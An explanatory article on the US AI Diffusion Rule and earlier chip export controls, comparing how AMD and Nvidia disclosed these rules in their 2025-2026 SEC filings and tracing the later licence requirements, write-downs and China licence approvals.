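# AMD's 2024 annual report and the AI Diffusion Rule

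## US chip export rules up to January 2025 and how the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a January 2025 US regulation that extended export licensing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to every country. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. Weeks after its release, the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) filed its fiscal 2024 Form 10-K, the annual report that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires of US listed companies. AMD warned investors at length about export controls but did not name the new rule in the business description, risk factors or management discussion.

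AMD and its larger rival Nvidia sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, chips that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The two most relevant products here are AMD's Instinct MI300X and Nvidia's H100. Data centers buy them in bulk. AMD sells the MI300X on boards of eight, and the H100 goes into servers that hold up to eight.

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. BIS sorts goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination and the buyer's identity. Officials then review each application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial", which sets the default outcome.

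### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first put broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, with a rule aimed at China that covered advanced chips (classified as 3A090), computers containing them (4A090) and some chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the licence requirement for China but changed the technical limits that determine which chips need a licence. It also extended the controls to more countries to make evasion harder, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). Most of the changes took effect on 17 November 2023. The 2023 rule is the only chip rule that AMD describes in detail in its annual report.

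BIS measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips that work in different number formats. A GPU typically does half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way. Within 3A090, the 3A090.a band covers the most powerful chips and 3A090.b covers weaker ones.

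Under the 2023 rule, BIS also required a licence for controlled chips going to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer's data center was. There were 22 such countries, including China, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says the change was made to close a loophole that let Chinese companies set up servers in a third country and train their models there.

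BIS created a lighter procedure for less powerful chips, called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The seller notifies BIS before shipping to China or another embargoed country, and the government decides within 25 days whether the shipment may go ahead or needs a full licence, according to Hughes Hubbard. Weaker data-center products can use the procedure but those in the upper band cannot, so a chip's exact TPP could determine whether it had any quick route to Chinese customers.

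### A licence requirement for every country

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and it took effect that day. The Federal Register published it on 15 January. The compliance date for exporters was 15 May 2025, according to the notice reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and the date for some data center security terms was 15 January 2026.

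Parts of the rule worked from the start, though. In BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency told companies that they could use some of the new exceptions at once, and that it would count exports against the new national limits from 13 January. AMD thus filed its annual report when the rule was already law and its main compliance date was about three months off. (BIS never enforced the May requirements, because it had by then decided to rescind the rule, as Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).)

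The regulatory text, archived online in AGORA's AI policy collection as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), begins by requiring a licence to send an upper-band chip, or a computer containing one, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered chips made abroad with specified US technology or equipment, which matters for companies like Nvidia, whose H100 is made by TSMC of Taiwan. Chips in the weaker band still needed a licence only for an older, shorter list of countries.

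Exceptions and review policies then divided the world into three groups. Lawyers and journalists soon called them tiers, a word not found in the regulatory text.

The list of close allies had 18 names besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer there could receive any quantity of chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in a place on the list. The buyer still had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside the group without permission, so the White House's description of this as "no restrictions" was slightly too strong.

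License applications for Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. The parent test from 2023 still applied, so a Chinese-owned data center in France got the same treatment as one in Shanghai.

The middle tier covered all remaining countries, about 150 according to *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a critical commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the chips licensed for a country reached 790,000,000 TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, and would refuse applications after that. BIS could raise the limit by up to 100% for a country whose government gave the United States suitable assurances.

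A country's cap covered chips from all sellers, so a large order for AMD's chips would have left less room for Nvidia's, and vice versa. Sellers also had to attach a purchase order or equivalent contract to each licence application, and licences would generally have lasted one year.

Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. Under License Exception Low Processing Performance, a buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent company and counted shipments from all sellers, so a firm could not get a larger allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries or suppliers. A separate exception let chips move between private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production and storage, so that the worldwide licence requirement did not disrupt the supply chain.

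### What the limits meant in chips

Dividing a cap by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips it allows. The speeds used to calculate TPP come from the makers' data sheets. Both companies advertise a "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, but TPP uses the lower "dense" speed.

Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 in its SXM version, with a footnote that the figure halves without sparsity. That leaves 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. AMD lists a dense 8-bit speed of 2,614.9 trillion for the MI300X, and 2,614.9 × 8 gives about 20,919. Rounding down to whole chips:

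| Limit | TPP | H100 chips | MI300X chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 1,285 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,898 | 37,764 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,797 | 75,528 |

*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet issued with the rule, lists limits of roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs for a small order, 50,000 for a country and 100,000 after an agreement. These counts match the H100 column almost exactly, but they overstate by about a third how many a buyer of AMD's chip could have had.

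Each MI300X has about 32% more total processing performance (TPP) than an H100, so about 24% fewer fit under a country's cap. A future chip twice as fast as the H100 would have filled the cap at 24,949 units. BIS had fixed the cap in TPP through 2027, so each faster generation would have lowered the number of chips a middle-tier country could import, although the total computing power would have stayed the same. The effect on a seller's revenue would have depended on whether prices per chip rose as quickly as speed.

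TPP also leaves out memory, so the cap favoured AMD's customers in this respect. The MI300X has up to 192 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. For the same TPP, a country that filled its cap with MI300Xs would have had roughly 1.8 times as much GPU memory as one that bought only H100s.

### Validated end users

Large data center operators could also get chips outside the national caps. BIS could approve a buyer once, as a "validated end user", and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule created two versions of this status for data centers.

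Companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval would let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group, but they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For example, a US cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have put at most 250,000 outside the allied countries and 70,000 in any single country there.

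National validated end user status was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries, but each approval covered a single country. Each approved company had its own allowance, which rose from 633,000,000 TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. The 2027 allowance equals 319,858 H100s or 242,074 MI300Xs, more than six times the ordinary cap for a whole country.

Chips bought by either kind of validated company did not count against the host country's allocation. The country cap therefore limited only large buyers that BIS had not vetted. A middle-tier country with two or three approved operators could have hosted far more than 50,000 advanced GPUs.

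Approval required operators to meet demanding federal security standards, report their chip counts to BIS twice a year and screen their staff. The rule also banned windows in core server areas. Operators had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or specified networking equipment from makers in embargoed countries. That condition, at least, favored American chipmakers, because it would have shut Chinese competitors out of some of the largest data centers in the world.

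### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, those whose developers keep the weights private. BIS set the initial threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

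Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence, with a presumption of denial for users from outside the allied group. Companies from the United States and its close allies could still store their own weights abroad in facilities that met the security terms, except in embargoed countries. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best published one, even if their training used more than 10^26 operations. The capability threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved.

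One condition of the AI Diffusion Rule affected chipmakers indirectly, through their customers. A buyer using the exception for allies had to promise not to rent its chips to companies from outside the allied group for training controlled models, unless BIS agreed. This could reduce a cloud provider's foreign business even where the rule didn't limit its chip purchases.

### The government's case and the industry's objection

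The Biden administration argued that advanced AI models would soon help hostile governments and other malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Older controls aimed at China left openings for smuggling and for the use of data centers elsewhere. The administration believed a worldwide system would close those gaps and keep the training of the most powerful models in the United States and allied countries. The White House still wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", and expected the small-order exception to cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders. Much of the security argument rested on BIS's forecast of what models would enable as they continued to improve. The argument for acting early was that chips would be hard to get back once installed abroad.

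Industry groups answered that the limits would hand foreign markets to competitors. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" (quoted in Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs*). Brookings argued that countries that cannot rely on American chips have a reason to build computing systems without them, which costs American companies sales and influence. The argument is weakest for small customers and approved operators, whom the caps did not affect. It is stronger for a government or local company that wanted tens of thousands of chips and could not or would not meet BIS's conditions, if another supplier could fill the order. The associations were also angry about the process. The White House pointed to ten months of engagement that included industry representatives, but the National Foreign Trade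 Council complained in a joint letter to the president that BIS had not first published a proposal for comment (NFTC, 2025). BIS took comments only after the rule was in force, and received 67 (BIS, 2025).

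## Nvidia's report of the same month compared with AMD's

Nvidia filed its annual report on 26 February 2025, three weeks after AMD filed its *Form 10-K* (2025). Nvidia's report names the AI Diffusion Rule in the business description, the risk factors and management's discussion of the year's results, while AMD's doesn't name it in any of these sections.

### How Nvidia described the rule

Two paragraphs about the rule appear word for word in all three parts of Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025). Nvidia said that after a 120-day delay the rule would, "unless modified", impose a worldwide licence requirement on products classified as 3A090.a or 4A090.a. The requirement would also cover related software and technology, any system containing a covered chip, and future products above the performance limits. Nvidia gave no calendar date, but the compliance date was 15 May, 120 days after the rule's publication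 on 15 January.

It then listed eleven current products, including the A100 and H100, the newer Blackwell chips (B100, B200 and GB200) and a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada. The H20 was not on the list. Nvidia had designed chips for China that needed no licence, and the new worldwide requirement would not have affected those sales.

The phrase "Tier 2" also appears in all three parts, but Nvidia explained it only in the risk factors. There it wrote that the rule would divide the world into three tiers, "relegating most countries to 'Tier 2' status", and said that over 150 countries were in Tier 2. It also mentioned the two kinds of approved data center operator, but called them "verified" end users instead of "validated", the term BIS used.

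Nvidia's report did not mention the national caps or the exemption for small orders, which the White House expected to cover most orders. An investor could learn from the report that the rule would restrict most countries, but not which ones or how many chips Nvidia could still have sold there.

### Harm that Nvidia expected and harm it had already suffered

Nvidia's risk factors contain six predictions about the rule. Nvidia expected the rule to shrink the market for American computing products by limiting shipments to Tier 2 countries and to Tier 2 companies' subsidiaries in allied countries. The limits would also apply to the resale or transfer of products that Nvidia had sold years before.

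Nvidia in effect warned that the rule would strengthen customers that were also its competitors. Companies with universal validated status could build large data centers abroad outside the national caps, and Nvidia warned that they might fill them with their own chips "rather than selecting products based on merit". Large American cloud companies were obvious candidates for the status, and the same filing lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud companies that design their own AI hardware. Nvidia separately predicted that customers would invest in alternatives outside the reach of US regulation, including foreign ones.

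Nvidia also expected new compliance work for itself, its customers and its distributors, and a higher risk that other countries would retaliate with tariffs or export controls. It said the licence requirement could delay product development, interfere with support for existing customers and force it to move some operations to other countries. This last worry looks overstated, because BIS had included a supply chain exception in the rule, which Nvidia did not mention.

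All six predictions use "would", "could" or "may". The harm that Nvidia reported as fact came from earlier controls, or from the general habit of changing them:

- It had moved some testing, validation and distribution out of China and Hong Kong after the 2022 controls.
- It had received no licences to ship its restricted products to China, and understood that its partners and customers had received none either.
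- Customers outside China had begun to design American chips out of their products, and foreign governments had asked Nvidia's customers to buy from competitors.
- Its competitive position "has been harmed by the existing export controls".

Nvidia named no customer or government behind the third claim, so outsiders cannot check it. The evidence on China is firmer but more mixed. Nvidia's data center revenue there grew during the year, but China's share of the company's data center revenue stayed well below its level before October 2023. Nvidia's total revenue rose 114% in the same year. The company could still have lost ground in China, but the loss would consist of sales it might otherwise have made, which it did not estimate.

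### Nvidia's statements in January

Nvidia publicly criticized the rule on the day BIS announced it, six weeks before its own annual report. In a statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Fortune (2025) described the statement as unusually blunt. Finkle argued that the rule would do nothing for American security, "rig market outcomes", stifle competition, and undermine the innovation behind America's lead. He praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI, a week before Trump returned to office, and said he looked forward to a return to its policies.

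Finkle wrote that the new rule would control technology already found in "mainstream gaming PCs", but the list of covered products in Nvidia's annual report contains no gaming card. The list is not exhaustive, and he may have meant the underlying technology. Nvidia's list for the October 2023 rule does include a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Finkle also wrote that the new rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", but Nvidia did not attribute any lost sale to it in the annual report.

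Four days after the statement, Nvidia described the rule to investors in much more neutral language in a Form 8-K, the short report that a listed company files about events between its regular reports. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the licence requirement, the product list and the date of 15 May, and notes that the incoming administration might change or withdraw the rule. The company promised to send comments to BIS, but did not predict any harm or give a figure for lost revenue. The February annual report repeats two paragraphs from this filing almost word for word.

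### The two annual reports side by side

The table covers what each company wrote about export controls in its annual report.

| | Nvidia, 26 February 2025 | AMD, 5 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the AI Diffusion Rule | Yes, in three parts | No |
| Describes tiers | Yes | No |
| Describes national caps | No | No |
| China controls | 2022 controls, July 2023 notice, October 2023 rule | October 2023 rule, additions to the Entity List |
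| Products | Model by model | "Certain" Instinct chips and Versal FPGAs |
| Licence history | No China licences; slow process and onerous conditions elsewhere | None given |
| Harms claimed | Competitive harm already suffered, more predicted | Some shipments blocked without a licence; other harm possible |
| Loss in dollars | None | None |

(The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, are chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture.)

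Nvidia's account of its licence history gave investors the most information that they could not have learned from the regulations. Both companies described the NAC notification procedure for weaker chips. AMD explained that it had to notify BIS before it shipped certain Versal chips to China, and warned that BIS might then block the sale or demand a licence application. Nvidia reported that the procedure had produced no approvals for its customers in China. It added that licences for other restricted countries, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, came slowly and with heavy conditions, even for systems too small to train the most advanced models.

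In one passage the companies used almost the same sentences. Both warned that the United States had imposed unilateral controls on GPUs, that more were likely, and that such controls could cut off some or all of their customers in China and elsewhere. The main differences are that Nvidia's version calls the existing controls "worldwide" and adds, after "China", the 150 or so countries in Tier 2 under the AI Diffusion Rule. AMD's wording is broad enough to cover a worldwide licensing system, so its investors had notice of the general risk, but AMD did not tell them in this passage that the government had already published such a system.

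Each company also warned that controls could put it at a disadvantage to competitors not subject to them. Nvidia went further and claimed a "disproportionate impact" on itself. Neither company gave an example of a rival that had benefited in this way. The AI Diffusion Rule set the same limits for both companies, so it gave neither an obvious advantage over the other.

### Why the two reports differ

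Nvidia filed its report three weeks after AMD, but this explains little of the difference between the two. Nvidia had a usable description of the rule by 17 January, 19 days before AMD filed, and AMD could have written something similar from the published text. The extra time may have helped Nvidia work out its list of harms, which is missing from its January filing. AMD's managers may also have expected the new administration to drop the rule, though nothing in AMD's filing suggests this. Nvidia saw the same possibility and still reported the rule.

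Nvidia's past reporting habits explain more of the difference. When BIS issued the October 2023 controls, Nvidia reported them at once in its *Form 8-K* (2023), even though it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. Its January 2025 filing on the AI Diffusion Rule also described a second new rule, on checks by chip factories and packaging companies, which Nvidia did not expect to affect its operations at all. Nvidia evidently reported new chip controls by name whether or not it expected a loss, and its annual report then listed them in date order.

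AMD wrote about export controls differently from Nvidia. Its risk factor went from Entity List additions in 2019 to the October 2023 rule without describing the October 2022 controls, and it concentrated on measures that already affected AMD's products or its joint ventures in China. The AI Diffusion Rule was not yet such a measure, because its licence requirement was still three months away. This reading is reasonable, but one annual report is not enough to show that AMD usually writes about controls this way.

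Nvidia's data center business brought in $115.2 billion in the fiscal year, according to a summary by Game Industry Library. That was about 88% of the $130.5 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2025) announced. AMD reported "more than $5 billion" from Instinct accelerators in 2024, roughly a fifth of its $25.8 billion in revenue. Nvidia's data center revenue was therefore up to 23 times AMD's Instinct sales, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment.

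Foreign sales add to Nvidia's exposure by an unknown amount. Customers outside the United States accounted for 53% of its revenue, or about $69 billion. Nvidia assigns sales to countries by billing address, even when the final customer is elsewhere. The $69 billion therefore includes sales billed to Taiwan, a close ally under the rule, and leaves out chips that an American cloud company bought in the United States and installed in a Tier 2 country.

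Nvidia clearly had more money at stake, but it is conjecture that AMD left the rule out for this reason. A fifth of revenue is a lot for any company, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had just presented Instinct sales as one of the year's achievements. The national caps could also affect a small seller, since all suppliers shared them.

Nvidia's opposition to the rule probably affected how it described the harms. In the January statement, Finkle had praised a policy under which companies could "win on merit", and in the February risk factors Nvidia complained that approved operators might not choose chips on merit. "Relegating" is also a word a lobbyist would use. Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn, so it had a reason to stress the damage, and it left out several terms that would have limited that damage. Some one-sidedness is normal in risk factors, though, because they exist to describe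 what could go wrong. Nvidia's opposition also cannot explain why it named the rule at all, because it had already done that in the neutral filing of 17 January.

There is less evidence of AMD's position. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that in May 2025 Su called for "a balance" between export controls for national security and the widest possible adoption of American technology. This is milder than Finkle's statement, but Su was speaking about controls in general, three months after AMD filed its annual report, so her remark does not show what AMD thought of the AI Diffusion Rule in February. Any difference in the companies' opposition is also hard to separate from their size, since Nvidia, the larger company, had more to lose.

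Nvidia's warning was longer than AMD's but proved no better as a forecast. BIS dropped the rule two days before the compliance date, according to Morrison Foerster, so the predictions about Tier 2 sales and approved operators were never tested. That spring's large export-control charges came from new licence requirements for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, chips made for China. AMD had come close to describing this risk in February, when it warned that BIS might not accept that AMD's alternative products, which it meant to sell without a licence, fell outside the controls, or might write new regulations to cover them. Nvidia had given a similar general warning about unsold inventory.

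Investors in February could not know any of this. The rule was law, and its main requirements were due to take effect eleven weeks after Nvidia filed. Readers of Nvidia's report could look up the rule, see which products it covered and ask the company how much it sold in the countries concerned. AMD's warning that BIS "may issue new licensing requirements" gave investors much less information, and the same warning would have been reasonable in almost any recent year.

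## What happened to the rule and to chip sales, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the US government began to require licences to export two chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The companies had designed both chips to be sold in China without a licence. Nvidia learned of the requirement on 9 April. On 16 April AMD reported in a Form 8-K that the requirement applied to the MI308 and that it might have to record charges of up to about $800 million. In early May AMD estimated that it would lose about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025 because of the requirement.

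This requirement was separate from the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applied to companies with a parent in one of those countries, as AMD explained in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 29 March. An MI308 bound for a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia therefore needed a licence too.

### How a licence requirement becomes an accounting loss

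A company must value its inventory at its cost or its expected selling price, whichever is lower. AMD had made the MI308 for Chinese customers. Once it needed a licence to sell them the chips, and could not say whether or when it would get one, the amount it could expect to earn from the chips fell sharply. AMD had to reduce their value in its accounts and record the reduction as a cost. It had already spent much of the money making the chips, but it recorded the loss only when the government's decision made them hard to sell.

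AMD's estimate also included purchase commitments. Chip designers order from factories and memory suppliers months ahead, often with no right to cancel. When a company must still pay for parts it can no longer use, it records the expected loss immediately. On 29 March 2025 AMD had about $8.2 billion of unconditional commitments across all its products, including $5.6 billion for the rest of that year.

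Lost revenue differs from the inventory charge because it uses selling prices and includes chips that the company has neither built nor ordered. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and sells for $12,000, and the company has 1,000 in stock but planned to sell 2,000 that year. If the stock becomes worthless, the charge is $6 million and the lost revenue is $24 million.

Adding the two figures would count part of the loss twice. In a simplified case where AMD had expected its $1.5 billion in revenue from exactly the chips behind the $800 million charge, it would have made a gross profit of $700 million on them. With no sales, it loses $800 million, so its profit is $1.5 billion lower than planned, not $2.3 billion.

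AMD recorded the charge in the second quarter of 2025, as part of its cost of sales. Subtracting the first and third quarters from the nine-month totals in AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 27 September gives second-quarter revenue of $7,685 million and an operating loss of $134 million. Without the charge, AMD would have made an operating profit of roughly $666 million.

Nvidia recorded its loss sooner because its fiscal quarter ran until 27 April. It had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded $4.5 billion after finding other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

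Nvidia's charge was more than five times AMD's, but each was about a tenth of the company's revenue for the quarter. By that measure, AMD was as exposed as Nvidia to a sudden change in China policy.

### BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The agency said it would publish a formal notice of rescission and later issue a replacement rule.

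AMD had first named the rule in its risk factors only days earlier, in its report for the March quarter. In a new paragraph, it gave the compliance date and warned that the rule might limit some transactions, require new licences, delay shipments or force changes to products. The paragraph did not name any AMD product or country group, or mention the national caps.

It also described the rule's scope poorly. AMD wrote that the rule extended licensing requirements worldwide to deals involving buyers or uses linked to the development or spread of AI. But BIS had tied the requirement to the chip's classification, regardless of how the buyer planned to use the chip. An investor relying on AMD's description could have thought the rule didn't cover sales to a bank or a weather service.

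AMD may have added the paragraph in May rather than February because it writes about controls when they are about to affect it. The compliance date was much closer by May, and AMD had learned nothing essential about the regulation's terms since February, because they had been public since January. AMD's later practice fits this explanation less well. In its September-quarter report, it described a new BIS rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, although the government had already said that it would suspend enforcement for a year.

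After May 2025 AMD kept the paragraph on the AI Diffusion Rule and edited it:

| AMD report | Effect of the rule | Status given | Source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 29 March 2025 | "imposes new restrictions" | Compliance due 15 May | The rule itself |
| Quarter to 27 September 2025 | "imposes new restrictions" | BIS intends to rescind it | Replacement rules |
| Fiscal year 2025 | "would have imposed new restrictions" | BIS intends to rescind it | Replacement and existing rules |
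| Quarter to 27 June 2026 | "would have imposed new restrictions" | BIS intends to rescind it | Replacement and existing rules |

AMD's list of possible harms hardly changed. In May 2025 the company applied it to a published rule. By the September quarter it applied the same list, in the same words, to replacement rules that BIS had not written. All four reports also contained the same typo, expressing uncertainty about whether BIS would grant licences "in a timely matter" instead of "manner".

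The present tense in the September-quarter report was odd but defensible, because BIS had said it would not enforce the rule but had not repealed it. The annual report's "would have imposed" better describes what happened in practice, although it could make readers think the rule never took legal effect.

In its report for the quarter ending 27 June 2026, AMD still wrote that BIS intended to formally rescind and replace the rule. This is good evidence that BIS had done neither more than a year after its announcement, since AMD's lawyers had every reason to notice. It isn't conclusive, because AMD had copied the paragraph unchanged from its annual report, and it doesn't cover the second half of 2026. On this evidence, the rule formally remained in place, though BIS had promised not to apply it.

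Nvidia updated its disclosure sooner than AMD. In its quarterly report of late May 2025, it told investors about the planned rescission and warned that a replacement could bring new restrictions. Both companies ended up disclosing much the same thing, that the old rule was going away and that it was unclear what would follow.

### Licences for the MI308

The government eventually licensed some MI308 sales. In August 2025, officials said they expected to receive 15% of the revenue, an arrangement that also covered Nvidia's H20. AMD cautiously described this as an "expectation", noted that the government had published no regulation establishing it, and warned that any request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. AMD was still using nearly the same words in mid-2026.

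AMD had received some licences by the time it reported its third-quarter results in November, but those results included no revenue from MI308 shipments to China (AMD, 2025). In the fourth quarter, AMD took in about $390 million from these chips, 15 per cent of which would be a little under $60 million.

If AMD's May estimate of $1.5 billion in lost 2025 sales was accurate, the late shipments reduced the loss to about $1.1 billion. In the fourth quarter AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge because it could now sell chips it had written down, which left a net charge of about $440 million for 2025.

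A reversal of this kind makes that quarter's sales of the chips look far more profitable than ordinary sales, because the company has already counted the cost of the chips. This reversal was so large that, if it covered only the chips sold in that quarter, AMD would have been selling them for barely more than they cost. It probably also covered chips or materials that AMD expected to use later.

AMD forecast only about $100 million of MI308 revenue from China for the first quarter of 2026 and included no further sales there in its outlook, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary of the company's results call, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

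### Stronger chips and the 2026 licences

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS replaced its presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

AMD's MI325 falls just under that limit. It has the same dense 8-bit speed as the MI300X, which gives it a TPP of about 20,919. In February 2026 the government granted AMD some licences to ship the MI325 to Chinese customers. A year earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports of chips this powerful to most of the world and presumptively denied them to China.

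Under the licences, every MI325 must enter the United States for inspection before it goes to a customer in China, and AMD has to pay a 25% tariff when it enters. The tariff is on firmer legal ground than the 15% share, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

AMD also did not know whether China would let the chips in. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In every report from the September quarter of 2025 to mid-2026, AMD said MI308 sales depended on China's import controls as well as on customer demand and US licences.

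The mid-2026 report adds two decrees, numbers 834 and 835, that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued that year. They expand the authorities' power to act against foreign companies that carry out other countries' export controls. AMD warned that it could face conflicting legal duties because obeying the American rules might expose it to Chinese countermeasures. It did not report that China had taken any against it.

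### How many chips the government approved

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of applications for Nvidia and AMD chips, which gave outsiders their first detailed view of the licensing. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the other applications may still have been pending rather than refused.

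The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, among others, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for just under a third of the approved chips.

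For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed a middle-tier country about 50,000 H100s over three years. A plain count exaggerates the contrast, because the approved chips may include much weaker models. But suppose that every one of them had been an H20, with a TPP of 2,368. The total would still be about 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times the cap for a country such as India or Poland. (Small orders and approved operators would have come on top of the cap.)

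The records, however, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and they do not confirm that any of the chips arrived. The lack of confirmed deliveries is consistent with AMD's MI308 revenue, since AMD had received some licences before December 2025. It also fits the company's doubts about whether China would allow imports of the MI325.

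Other reporting from 2026 also points to weak sales of the most powerful chips. In September, DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) described Nvidia as gradually withdrawing from that part of the Chinese market. AMD was putting more effort into AI PCs, small computers for running AI agents, and partnerships with local developers and universities.

AI chips were only part of AMD's business in China. Its total sales there, including Hong Kong, rose 24%, from $6,231 million in 2024 to $7,751 million in 2025, according to the copy of its accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting*, even though AMD could sell no MI308s in China for months of 2025. China's share of total revenue fell from 24% to 22% because sales elsewhere grew faster. The figures are based on billing address, so they do not show where customers used the products.

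AMD's data center business kept growing despite the restrictions. Its revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Part of that increase came from server processors rather than AI chips. AMD might well have grown faster with free access to China.

### The warnings of February 2025 and what followed

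Nvidia gave the most specific warning of February 2025, about the AI Diffusion Rule. The warning was never tested, because BIS abandoned the rule before its main requirements applied.

AMD's most accurate warning was that its alternative products for China might still become subject to export controls. Two months later, AMD needed a licence to export one of them, the MI308, to China. AMD had not named the chip or said how much it could lose, so investors could have learned from the warning that such a loss was possible, but not that it might reach $800 million.

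Nvidia's general warning about unsold stock also came true, costing the company $4.5 billion. Nvidia's list of products covered by the AI Diffusion Rule correctly left out the H20, the chip behind the loss, so a reader who used the list to judge which products were at risk would have missed it.

AMD was slow to update its wording. In the report for the March 2025 quarter, it repeated a warning from its February annual report, that alternative products below the limits "may not be successful", and a few sentences later announced that the government had restricted the MI308. By mid-2026 it had revised the passage and added a new concern that BIS might not raise its performance limits as chips improve. This matters for the MI325, whose TPP of just below 21,000 leaves almost no room for a faster successor under the same licensing policy.

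Both companies had also warned that controls would help their competitors. The evidence for this remains thin. AMD stated as fact in its reports that the restrictions make it easier for Chinese rivals to develop and sell their own chips. This is plausible, since customers who cannot buy American chips must buy something else. But AMD named no customer it had lost to a Chinese supplier, and Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid American chips would also shift sales to Chinese suppliers.
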